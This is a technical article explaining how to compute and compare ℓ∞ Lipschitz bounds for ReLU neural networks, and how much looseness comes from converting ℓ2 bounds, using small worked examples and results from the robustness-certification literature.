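# Lipschitz bounds for neural networks in the ℓ∞ norm, and how they compare with bounds converted from ℓ2

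## Lipschitz constants, norms and certified radii

A Lipschitz bound for a function is a number L such that the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who first wrote the condition down in an 1864 study of Fourier series. Such bounds matter for neural networks because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the class the network predicts. A small enough L rules out all such alterations up to a computable size.

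The size of a change to an input depends on the norm used to measure it. Work on image classifiers often uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel value, while many tools for bounding networks use the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean distance. Multiplying an ℓ2 bound by √n, where n is the number of input values, gives a valid ℓ∞ bound. The question is how much tighter a bound the direct ℓ∞ computation gives than this conversion.

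### Networks and norms

A feed-forward ReLU network alternates two operations. It multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector, then applies the activation ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each entry of the result. With k hidden layers, the computation runs

h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), …, F(x) = Wₖ₊₁hₖ + bₖ₊₁.

A classifier has one output, or logit, per class, and it predicts the class with the largest logit.

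For a vector v, the ℓ1 norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the ℓ2 norm ‖v‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ∞ norm ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute value among them. A colour photograph in the standard test set CIFAR-10 has 32 by 32 pixels and consists of 3,072 numbers, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 allows each number to move up or down by as much as 8 of the 255 brightness steps, independently of the rest. If every number changes by the full amount, the picture looks faintly grainy. The ℓ∞ norm of that change is about 0.03, its ℓ2 norm about 1.7 and its ℓ1 norm about 96. If a single number changes from 0 to 1 instead, all three norms equal 1. The faint grain is therefore by far the smaller change in the ℓ∞ norm but the larger one in the ℓ2 norm.

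### The ℓ∞ constant as a gradient norm

For a network f with a single output, the ℓ∞ constant is the smallest L for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖∞ for all inputs x and y.

The ℓ2 constant is the same thing with ‖x − y‖₂ on the right.

If an adversary can change each coordinate of x by at most ε, the way to raise a linear function f(x) = g·x the most is to change every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of the sign of its coefficient. This raises f by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), or ε‖g‖₁, so the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of f is ‖g‖₁. If the ℓ2 norm of the whole change is limited to ε instead, the best change is a step of length ε along g. This raises f by ε‖g‖₂, so the ℓ2 constant is ‖g‖₂. In both cases the constant is the dual norm of g, which is the largest value of g·δ over all δ of norm at most 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

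The ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of f is the largest ℓ1 norm that its gradient takes anywhere. Along the straight line from x to y, f changes at a rate given by the dot product of its gradient with y − x, which is at most ‖∇f‖₁ ‖y − x‖∞. Because f is nearly linear over a short enough step, a short step from the point where ‖∇f‖₁ is largest, in the direction given by the signs of the gradient, comes arbitrarily close to this bound.

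The textbook theorem assumes a smooth function, but ReLU has a kink at zero, where the gradient does not exist. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) proved that the formula holds for every Lipschitz function if a generalised gradient, built from the gradients at nearby smooth points, replaces the gradient at the kinks. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, and for such functions *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) simplifies the formula to the largest norm over the pieces, so the kinks between them can be ignored.

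On each piece the chain rule gives the gradient as a product, which Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, take as their starting point:

∇f(x) = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ ⋯ Dₖ Wₖ₊₁ᵀ.

Each Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the neurons in hidden layer i. The slope is 1 for a neuron that is on (positive input) and 0 for one that is off. The activation pattern is the full list of which neurons are on and which are off. Biases do not appear in the product, but they help determine which patterns occur.

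### A network with two neurons

The smallest useful example has two inputs, one hidden layer of two neurons, and no biases:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two neurons, the product above gives the gradient (s₁ − s₂, s₁ + s₂). The neurons have four activation patterns.

| Pattern (s₁, s₂) | An input that produces it | f on that piece | Gradient | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm |
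|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 2x₂ | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | 2 | √2 |
| (0, 1) | (0, −1) | x₂ − x₁ | (−1, 1) | 2 | √2 |
| (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

All four occur, so the last two columns show that f has Lipschitz constant 2 in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. Three of the pieces attain the ℓ∞ constant, but only one attains the ℓ2 constant. On the piece around (0, 1), adding 0.1 to both coordinates raises f from 1 to 1.2, which is twice the ℓ∞ size of the step but only √2 times its ℓ2 size. The constants coincide because the gradient (0, 2) has a single nonzero entry, so its ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are equal. Any factor added by converting the ℓ2 bound to ℓ∞ therefore only makes the bound looser on this network.

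### True, formal and local constants

We can try every pattern when there are two neurons, but N neurons may have as many as 2ᴺ patterns, some of which may match no input. Computing the true constant requires knowing which patterns match an input, and this is hard enough that most methods don't compute it.

That substitute, the formal constant, is the largest gradient norm when each slope in the product can take any value from 0 to 1, regardless of the others. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) named it the formal global Lipschitz constant. It is never smaller than the true constant, because the allowed slopes include every combination that actually occurs. It ignores the biases, which the paper points out are needed to compute the true constant.

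For the two-neuron network the formal constant is the maximum of |s₁ − s₂| + |s₁ + s₂|, which equals twice the larger slope and so never exceeds 2. Formal and true constants agree, as they must whenever every pattern is reachable. They can differ on something even simpler. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as

x = 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

an example they use to show how automatic differentiation can return a wrong slope at a kink. Its gradient is 2 − s₁ − s₂. Away from zero exactly one of the two neurons is on, so the slope is always 1. If the slopes are free, both neurons may be off together, and the formal constant is 2. A method that relaxes the slopes in this way will overstate the sensitivity of this function by a factor of two even if it solves its own problem perfectly.

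The Lipschitz constant can also be computed over a stated set of inputs, such as a small box around one image. This local constant is never larger than the global one. Splittgerber computed both exactly, in ℓ2, for a network that predicts wine quality from eleven inputs. The network has two hidden layers, and its activation sorts values in groups instead of using ReLU. The constant was 4.23 over all inputs and 3.32 on the box where each input lies between −0.1 and 0.1. It rose to 4.12 when the box extended to ±0.4 and reached 4.23 again by ±1. In the two-neuron network, both neurons stay off within ℓ∞ distance 1 of the point (−2, 0), so the local constant there is 0.

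### The certified radius

Suppose a classifier with logits F₁, F₂, … predicts class c at the input x. For each rival class j, the margin F_c(x) − F_j(x) is positive. Let L_j be the ℓ∞ constant of that difference, as a function of the input. After a change δ the margin has shrunk by at most L_j‖δ‖∞, so class j cannot catch up while ‖δ‖∞ is smaller than the margin divided by L_j. No class can catch up below the smallest of these quotients:

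r(x) = min over j ≠ c of (F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / L_j.

This is the certified radius, in the form that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) derived for any ℓp norm in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Replacing the exact L_j with an upper bound gives a smaller radius that is still valid. A bound three times too large gives a third of the radius.

The formula needs one constant per pair of classes. It takes less computation to bound each logit's Lipschitz constant separately, say by L, and use the fact that the constant of a difference is at most the sum of the two constants. A perturbation of size ε can then lower the top logit by at most Lε and raise a rival logit by at most Lε, so the certified radius is the margin divided by 2L. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) uses this rule for its networks, whose ℓ∞ constant is 1 by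 construction, so their certified radius is half the margin. The factor of 2 depends on the norm. In ℓ2, *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) uses a factor of only √2, because the two logits share a limited Euclidean change in the output vector. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the general factor for ℓp as 2 to the power 1 − 1/p, which is largest at ℓ∞, where it equals 2.

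Bounding each logit separately can halve the certified radius. The two-neuron network f can be written as the difference between two logits, A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At the input (1, 0.3) the logits are 1.3 and 0.7, so the margin is 0.6. Each logit has ℓ∞ constant 2, so the separate bounds give a radius of 0.6/4 = 0.15. The difference also has constant 2, which gives a radius of 0.6/2 = 0.3. This is the exact distance to a tie, because lowering x₂ by 0.3 makes the logits equal. The separate bounds are loose because they combine two changes that can't happen together, since lowering A as fast as possible requires decreasing x₁, while raising B as fast as possible requires increasing it. At every input to this classifier, the radius from the exact constant of f equals the distance to the nearest tie, so overestimating that constant by any factor divides the certified radius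 by the same factor.

Bounding the difference between two logits directly does not always improve on bounding each logit separately. If one logit is the negative of the other, their difference has twice the Lipschitz constant of either, so both methods give the same bound. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave the first guarantees tied to individual inputs. It used differences between logits and showed that the resulting radius is exact for every linear classifier.

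They also used local constants, and not only because these are tighter. An ideal robust classifier is nearly flat within each class and steep at the borders, and its global constant reflects only the steep part. Their version computes L_j on a ball of radius R around the input. The certified radius cannot exceed R, because the constant gives no bound outside the ball. A larger ball raises this cap but may also raise the constant, so one searches for the best R. If we add 1 to logit A in the classifier above, the input (−2, 0) has margin 1, and both neurons are off there. The global constant certifies a radius of 1/2. On the ball with R = 1 the local constant is 0, so the certified radius equals the cap of 1. Any larger ball contains points where a neuron turns on, which raises the constant to 2 and lowers the certified radius to 1/2. The best choice of R therefore certifies a radius of 1,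 although the nearest tie is at distance 1.5.

Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to measure why certified ℓ2 radii are smaller than the adversarial changes that attacks find, using a normally trained convolutional network. Replacing their upper bound on the Lipschitz constant with the estimated global constant increased the radius by a factor of 39.9. Using the local constant instead increased it by a further factor of 1.13, and the smallest adversarial change that an attack could find was 1.82 times that radius. They estimated both constants from sampled gradients, which gives values that are too low, so 39.9 overstates the first gap. Still, most of the difference came from the loose upper bound, and comparatively little came from dividing a margin by a constant.

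### Upper bounds and sampled estimates

The Lipschitz constant is in the denominator of the certified radius, so a certificate needs an upper bound on the constant. The largest gradient norm over many random inputs is easy to compute, but it is only a lower bound, because the gradient norm may be larger, by an unknown amount, at inputs that were not sampled.

Jordan and Dimakis measured the error against exact ℓ∞ values. Random sampling underestimated the true local constant by 42% on small networks trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and by 33% on synthetic data. A "radius" computed from an estimate that is 42% too low would be about 1.7 times as large as the one the true constant supports. CLEVER, the method of Weng and colleagues, fits an extreme value distribution to the sampled gradient norms to extrapolate to the maximum. In the same comparison, its estimate was 37% too low on the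 digits and 28% too high on the synthetic data, and a user who lacks the exact value cannot tell whether the estimate is too low or too high.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample applies a staircase function with 255 steps per unit to the network's input. This amounts to rounding to 8 bits, so it barely changes what the network does. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so sampled gradients are almost surely zero. Replacing each jump with a steep ramp makes the function Lipschitz with a large constant, and the ramps can be made so narrow that a random sample has an arbitrarily small chance of landing on one.

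Sampling cannot certify a radius, but it is surely more informative than the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants for tracking how sensitive a network becomes during training. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained a classifier on two-dimensional data, where a million sample points densely cover the whole input square. Those points gave an ℓ2 gradient norm of 144, compared with 136 from the training points alone and 389 from the product. For ResNet50, a large image classifier, the product exceeded the sampled value by some 40 orders of magnitude. A bound that loose certifies only radii too small to matter, so useful certificates need upper bounds closer to the true constant.

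All of this assumes exact arithmetic. Goodfellow notes that rounding turns any function on a computer into a series of tiny jumps, so strictly speaking it has no Lipschitz constant unless it is constant. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) treats certification under rounding as a separate problem.

### Certified accuracy

A certified prediction is stable but can still be wrong, so the usual score requires both stability and correctness. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. As Brau and colleagues note, it is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and stable, because a loose certificate may fail on an input where no attack could change the prediction. Running actual attacks gives an upper bound on the same share.

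The usual ℓ∞ values of ε are small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests at 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and at 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits are mostly pure black and white. To be certified at 8/255, a correctly classified image needs a margin over every other class of at least 8/255 times the bound on the Lipschitz constant. Doubling the bound doubles the margin required. A network can lose most of its certified accuracy to a modestly loose bound if its margins cluster just above the threshold, though it may lose hardly any if they are large.

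## Converting an ℓ2 bound to ℓ∞

Converting an ℓ2 bound takes one multiplication, so it is the baseline for direct methods. The conversion loosens the bound by a factor between 1 and √n, depending on the network.

### The inequality

For any change v to an input with n values,

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖v‖∞.

The sum of squares inside ‖v‖₂ contains the largest square, which gives the left half. Each of its n terms is at most the largest square, which gives the right half. Now let L₂ and L∞ be the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ constants of a network f with one output. For all inputs x and y,

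|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L₂ ‖x − y‖₂ ≤ √n · L₂ ‖x − y‖∞, and

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L∞ ‖x − y‖∞ ≤ L∞ ‖x − y‖₂.

The first line makes √n · L₂ a valid ℓ∞ bound, and the second makes L∞ a valid ℓ2 bound. Each constant is the smallest valid bound in its norm, so

L₂ ≤ L∞ ≤ √n · L₂.

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) gives the right half of the inequality in a remark, with other powers of n for other pairs of norms. On CIFAR-10, where n is 3,072, the ℓ∞ constant may be anywhere from 1 to 55.4 times the ℓ2 constant. Conversion always multiplies the ℓ2 bound by 55.4, so it loses at most that factor and may lose far less.

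### The loss on a single gradient

A linear function g·x has ℓ∞ constant ‖g‖₁ and ℓ2 constant ‖g‖₂, so conversion overstates its ℓ∞ constant by the factor

c(g) = √n · ‖g‖₂ / ‖g‖₁.

Dividing the numerator and denominator by n turns this ratio into the root mean square of the entries of g divided by their mean absolute value. The ratio depends only on how uneven the entries are in absolute value, so rescaling g or flipping signs doesn't change it.

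| Entries of the gradient | Conversion loss | At n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| All of equal size | 1 | 1 |
| Independent Gaussian | about √(π/2) | 1.25 |
| Gaussian on a tenth of the inputs, zero elsewhere | about √(10π/2) | 3.96 |
| One nonzero entry | √n | 55.4 |

The Gaussian row follows from the mean absolute value of a Gaussian variable, which is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The conversion loss is large only when the gradient's entries are very uneven in size. It exceeds 2 only when the standard deviation of their absolute values is more than √3 times the mean of those values.

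A ReLU network has many gradients, and the one with the largest ℓ1 norm need not be the one with the largest ℓ2 norm. The loss from converting the exact ℓ2 constant, √n · L₂/L∞, is at least the value of c at the gradient with the largest ℓ1 norm, because L₂ is at least that gradient's ℓ2 norm. The loss is at most the value of c at the gradient with the largest ℓ2 norm, because L∞ is at least that gradient's ℓ1 norm.

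The two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is a worst case for n = 2. Its gradient with the largest ℓ2 norm is (0, 2), which has a single nonzero entry. The converted bound is 2√2, or about 2.83, but the true ℓ∞ constant is 2. The conversion would be exact for the gradient (1, 1), but that gradient has a smaller ℓ2 norm and so doesn't determine the ℓ2 constant.

### Conversion loss and slack in the ℓ2 bound

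In practice nobody converts the exact ℓ2 constant, since computing it is NP-hard. One converts an upper bound B₂, and the looseness of the result relative to the true ℓ∞ constant is a product of two factors:

√n · B₂ / L∞ = (B₂ / L₂) · (√n · L₂ / L∞).

The first factor is the slack in the ℓ2 bound, and the second is the conversion loss. People easily confuse them because a poor converted bound looks the same whichever is responsible.

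Two small networks separate the looseness due to conversion from the slack in the ℓ2 bound itself. For the two-neuron network, the product of the layers' ℓ2 norms is √2 · √2 = 2, which is the exact ℓ2 constant. All of the looseness therefore comes from conversion, and a better ℓ2 method could not bring the converted bound below 2.83. The one-input network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1 in every norm. Conversion adds no looseness here because n = 1, but the norm product is again √2 · √2 = 2, so slack in the ℓ2 bound alone makes the result twice the true constant.

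### How current methods bound the ℓ2 constant

The norm product bound multiplies the spectral norms of the weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. Syed and Hu (2025) point out in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that the norm product bound holds for any activation with Lipschitz constant 1. It does not use the fact that ReLU's slope is never negative.

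LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, does use it. Take two inputs that differ by Δx. For neuron i, let aᵢ be the difference between the two values that enter the ReLU, and bᵢ the difference between the two values that leave it. Biases cancel in these differences. ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input, so bᵢ lies between 0 and aᵢ, which is the same as saying

bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≥ 0.

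This is the quadratic constraint on the activation's slope. Suppose we can find a number ρ and non-negative weights tᵢ, one per neuron, such that

ρ‖Δx‖₂² − (Δf)² − 2 Σ tᵢ bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≥ 0

for every choice of Δx and the bᵢ. For a real pair of inputs the sum is non-negative, so (Δf)² is at most ρ‖Δx‖₂², and √ρ is an ℓ2 bound. The left side is a quadratic expression in Δx and the bᵢ. It is non-negative everywhere exactly when its matrix of coefficients is positive semidefinite, and that matrix depends linearly on ρ and the tᵢ. Finding the smallest ρ is therefore a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem over such matrices that a solver can take to its global optimum.

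On the two-neuron network we can check the certificate by hand. With ρ = 4 and t₁ = t₂ = 2, the left side equals

2(a₁ − b₁)² + 2(a₂ − b₂)² + (b₁ + b₂)²,

which is never negative, so LipSDP proves the exact ℓ2 constant of 2. On ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) it gives 2, no better than the norm product. Its constraints treat each neuron separately, so a LipSDP bound never falls below the formal ℓ2 constant.

The original paper also had a version with extra constraints on pairs of neurons, but *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) cites a counterexample in which its output is not an upper bound. The extra constraints apply the slope condition to the difference between two neurons, and this difference can violate it. If the input of a neuron that is off rises by 1 and stays negative, while the input of a neuron that is on rises by 0.5, the first neuron's input rises more but its output rises less, so the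 difference has a negative slope. The valid versions use one weight per neuron (LipSDP-Neuron) or, to reduce computation, one per layer (LipSDP-Layer).

LipSDP is hard to use on large networks because its matrix has a row for every input and every neuron. Xu and Sivaranjani give its computational complexity as order k⁴m⁴ for k hidden layers of m neurons. In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a standard solver worked for an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, but ran out of memory on a 528 GB server for a small convolutional network whose matrix had 4,021 rows.

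Their own method, LipDiff, moves the matrix condition into the objective as a penalty on the matrix's largest eigenvalue. They prove that a large enough penalty leaves the optimum unchanged, and give an explicit value that suffices. Ordinary gradient descent on a GPU can then solve the problem. It starts from a point that reproduces the norm product, so stopping early should still give a bound no worse than that. On the small MNIST network, the norm product was 9.31, LipSDP gave 4.82 and LipDiff gave 4.90. On a CIFAR-10 network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers, whose matrix had 22,529 rows, LipDiff lowered the bound from the norm product's 35.45 to 14.82 in about 46 minutes. For AlexNet, an ImageNet-scale image classifier, they had to split the network and multiply the bounds of the parts, but the result was still 73% below the norm product.

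LipDiff does less well on deep networks. When Xu and Sivaranjani ran it on random networks with 50 layers, it returned values 10,000 to a million times the norm product, which its starting point should have ruled out. Their alternative, ECLipsE, splits the large matrix condition exactly into a chain of small ones, which is possible because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. The algorithm goes through the layers in order, picking each layer's weights tᵢ by solving an SDP of that layer's size and then passing a single matrix to the next. Picking the weights one layer at a time can miss the joint optimum, but the bounds were close to LipSDP's. The computational complexity falls to order km⁴.

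A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces each small SDP with a formula and has computational complexity of order km³. With 80 neurons per layer and a limit of 15 minutes, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50, while both new algorithms reached 100. Increasing the width was harder for ECLipsE, which exceeded its 30-minute limit at 50 layers once the width reached 300. ECLipsE-Fast handled a width of 1,000 at the same depth in 15.63 seconds.

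Syed and Hu observed that the formula in ECLipsE-Fast is one of many that work, since any diagonal matrix that satisfies a certain small matrix inequality at each layer gives a valid bound. The norm product also corresponds to a particular choice of weights in LipSDP. They derived four families of formulas. The best formula lowered the ECLipsE-Fast bound from 18.79 to 17.32 on an MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, and a different one lowered it from 74.57 to 67.64 on a random network with 100 layers of width 100. The formula that was best on the random network loosened the bound on the wider MNIST networks. Each formula is valid and takes little compute, so it makes sense to compute all the bounds and keep the smallest.

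These methods are still in use. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) use them to certify the stability of neural controllers, and describe the same tradeoff between tightness and computation. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) extend the layer-by-layer scheme to local ℓ2 constants. They narrow the range of slopes each neuron can take on a given ball of inputs, and the computation still grows only linearly with depth.

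All of this work reduces slack, which lowers the converted bound on the small MNIST network, where √n = 28, from about 261 to about 135. It does not change the conversion loss, and we cannot determine the size of that loss from these ℓ2 figures.

### Random networks

For networks at random initialisation, there is a theorem about the size of the conversion loss. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, consider a ReLU network with n inputs, one output, k hidden layers of width m and no biases. The weights are independent Gaussians, with variance 2/m in the hidden layers and 1 in the output layer. This is a variant of He initialisation, a common starting point for training. If m is at least a constant times n k⁶ ln(ek), where e is the base of the natural logarithm, then with high probability

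L₂ is of order √(n · ln(ek)), and L∞ is of order n · √(ln(ek)).

"Of order" means up to constant factors that do not depend on the dimension, depth or width. The ratio L∞/L₂ is therefore of order √n, the largest that the basic inequality allows. Converting the exact ℓ2 constant of such a network gives a bound that exceeds the exact ℓ∞ constant by at most a fixed factor, regardless of image size or network depth.

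We can see why by looking at a fixed nonzero input. The gradient there is a product of matrices ending with the first weight matrix, and the activation pattern behaves like independent coin flips. Once we fix those flips and all the later weights, the gradient is a Gaussian matrix applied to a fixed vector, so it is a Gaussian vector with independent entries. Its ℓ1 norm is of order n, its ℓ2 norm is of order √n, and its conversion loss is about 1.25.

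The hard part of the proof is showing that maximising over all inputs raises the ℓ2 norm only by a factor of order √(ln(ek)). Dirksen and colleagues do this by showing that few neurons switch on or off between nearby inputs. The value 1.25 doesn't necessarily apply to the global constants, because the maximising gradients are atypical and the theorem doesn't specify its constants.

At initialisation, by contrast, slack grows roughly exponentially with depth. A large square Gaussian matrix with entries of variance 2/m has spectral norm close to 2√2, so each extra hidden layer multiplies the norm product by about 2.8, while the true constant grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the depth. Slack is therefore the reason that converting a norm product on a deep random network can give an absurdly large bound.

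The theorem has limits even for random networks. For three hidden layers on CIFAR-10, the required width n k⁶ ln(ek) is about 4.7 million neurons per layer before any constant, far wider than networks in use. The lower bounds hold for any bias distribution, but the upper bounds are weaker with biases. For common choices such as Gaussian biases, √(ln(ek)) becomes √k + √(ln m), so the theorem no longer rules out a conversion loss that grows with depth. For random networks with one hidden layer, Latorre and colleagues found converted LipSDP bounds too large to fit on their plots, but those networks had sparse connections and uniformly distributed weights, which the theorem doesn't cover.

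Trained networks are even further from its assumptions, and Dirksen and colleagues leave them to future work. Training makes the first weight matrix depend on the later ones, which removes the independence behind the Gaussian argument. It may also make gradients uneven across input coordinates. For example, some pixels at the edge of MNIST images are black in every training example. The weights attached to these pixels receive no training signal, so weight decay, if used, shrinks them to near zero.

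Training for ℓ∞ robustness probably makes gradients even sparser, because it favours gradients with a small ℓ1 norm, and penalties on the ℓ1 norm tend to produce vectors with many zeros. Conversion may well give the loosest bounds for the networks where an ℓ∞ certificate is most wanted.

### Converting only at the first layer

There is a way to avoid part of the loss while keeping the ℓ2 machinery. Only the input needs the ℓ∞ norm, so we can measure the input in ℓ∞, the output of the first weight matrix in ℓ2, and everything afterwards in ℓ2. The ∞-to-2 norm of W₁ is

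‖W₁‖∞→2 = the largest value of ‖W₁v‖₂ over all v with ‖v‖∞ ≤ 1.

If B is an ℓ2 bound on the rest of the network, from the first layer's ReLUs to the output, then ‖W₁‖∞→2 · B bounds the ℓ∞ constant. Every v with ‖v‖∞ ≤ 1 has Euclidean length at most √n, so ‖W₁‖∞→2 is at most √n · ‖W₁‖₂. So the partial conversion is never worse than multiplying ‖W₁‖₂ · B by √n.

The gain depends on W₁. If the first layer gives nonzero weight to only 500 of the 784 MNIST pixels, ‖W₁‖∞→2 is at most √500 ≈ 22.4 times ‖W₁‖₂, instead of 28 times. If the first layer has a single neuron, the ∞-to-2 norm is the ℓ1 norm of its weights, and this step loses nothing. The bound does not improve on the two-neuron network, because W₁ stretches every vector by √2, including the corner (1, 1) of the box. So ‖W₁‖∞→2 = 2 = √2 · ‖W₁‖₂, and with B = √2 the bound is again 2.83. A very wide Gaussian first layer also stretches all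 directions almost equally, so the improvement at initialisation should be small.

Computing the ∞-to-2 norm exactly is hard in general, because the maximum lies at one of the 2ⁿ corners of the box. An upper bound is enough for a certificate. Entry i of W₁v is at most the ℓ1 norm of row i, so the ∞-to-2 norm is at most the square root of the sum of the squared ℓ1 row norms. It is also at most √n · ‖W₁‖₂, so the certificate can use the smaller of the two bounds.

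The partial conversion can give a better or worse bound than converting a LipSDP bound on the whole network. It can be worse because splitting off the first layer discards that layer's interaction with the rest. For example, a neuron with huge input weights and zero output weight inflates ‖W₁‖∞→2, but LipSDP on the whole network can remove its effect by setting its tᵢ to zero. One can compute both bounds and keep the smaller, or include a separate weight for each input as a variable in the SDP, which gives a direct bound that is never worse than converted LipSDP.

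### Converting certified radii

The largest ℓ∞ box inside a Euclidean ball of radius r has its corners on the sphere, at distance √n times its half-width from the center, so a certified ℓ2 radius of r gives a certified ℓ∞ radius of r/√n. For a global bound, this gives the same result as before, because dividing the margin by B₂ and then by √n is the same as dividing it by √n · B₂.

A common test radius for ℓ2 certificates on CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.14. Dividing by 55.4 leaves an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.65/255. That is less than one brightness step, so the converted certificate does not even cover raising every pixel value by the smallest amount an 8-bit image can record. The other direction shows how large an ℓ2 radius the usual ℓ∞ tests would need:

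| Data set | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (√n ≈ 55.4) | 2/255 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| MNIST (√n = 28) | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.4 |

An ℓ2 certificate that covers an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would need a radius of 1.74, about twelve times the common 36/255. A local ℓ2 Lipschitz constant must also be computed on a ball of radius 1.74 to cover the 8/255 box. Many neurons can switch state within so large a ball, which takes away much of the advantage of using a local bound.

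Comparisons between converted and direct radii should also account for the extra factor by which each certificate divides the margin, often √2 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ∞. These differ by a factor of 1.41, which is more than the factor of 1.25 lost in conversion for a Gaussian gradient.

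## Bounds computed directly from the weight matrices

The simplest direct bounds are formulas in the weight matrices, with nothing to optimise. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, compare four of them, called K*, K3, K1 and K4. None uses the biases, so none can fall below the formal constant, written K in this section. They satisfy

K ≤ K4 ≤ min(K1, K3) ≤ max(K1, K3) ≤ K*.

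K1 and K3 have no fixed order.

### The norm product K*

‖A‖∞ denotes the largest factor by which a matrix A can multiply a vector's ℓ∞ norm. Each entry of Av is a linear function of v, and its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm of the corresponding row of A, so ‖A‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row.

The gradient of the network, written as a row, is Wₖ₊₁ Dₖ Wₖ ⋯ D₁ W₁. Each slope matrix Dᵢ has norm at most 1, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so K is at most

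K* = ‖Wₖ₊₁‖∞ ⋯ ‖W₂‖∞ ‖W₁‖∞.

Syed and Hu call the ℓ2 version arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks, because it is easy to use. The ℓ∞ version is even easier, since summing the absolute values in each row needs no iterative algorithm. In the two-neuron network, W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and W₂ is (1, −1). Both have ℓ∞ norm 2, so K* = 2 · 2 = 4, twice the true constant of 2.

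### Sums over paths: K3

K* uses the worst row of every layer, even if the neuron with the worst row in one layer has hardly any effect on the next. K3 avoids this by keeping track of each neuron separately. When we multiply out the gradient, its entry for one input becomes a sum over all paths from that input to the output, with one neuron per hidden layer. Each path contributes the product of its weights and its slopes. The slopes lie between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most the sum of the absolute weight products. Adding this up over the inputs gives

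K3 = ‖ |Wₖ₊₁| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ‖∞,

where |A| is the matrix A with every entry replaced by its absolute value. To compute K3, one makes all weights positive, removes the biases and runs the network once on an input of all ones.

K3 is at most K*. The ℓ∞ norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values, so ‖|A|‖∞ = ‖A‖∞, and applying the product inequality to the matrices |Wᵢ| bounds K3 by K*. This argument fails in ℓ2, where taking absolute values can increase a matrix's norm. In the two-neuron network, W₁ stretches every vector by √2, but |W₁| consists of four ones and stretches (1, 1) by 2. The ℓ2 counterpart of K3 on this network is the length of (2, 2), about 2.83, which is worse than the ℓ2 norm product of 2. In ℓ∞, taking absolute values loosens the bound only when we multiply matrices, because positive and negative paths can no longer cancel.

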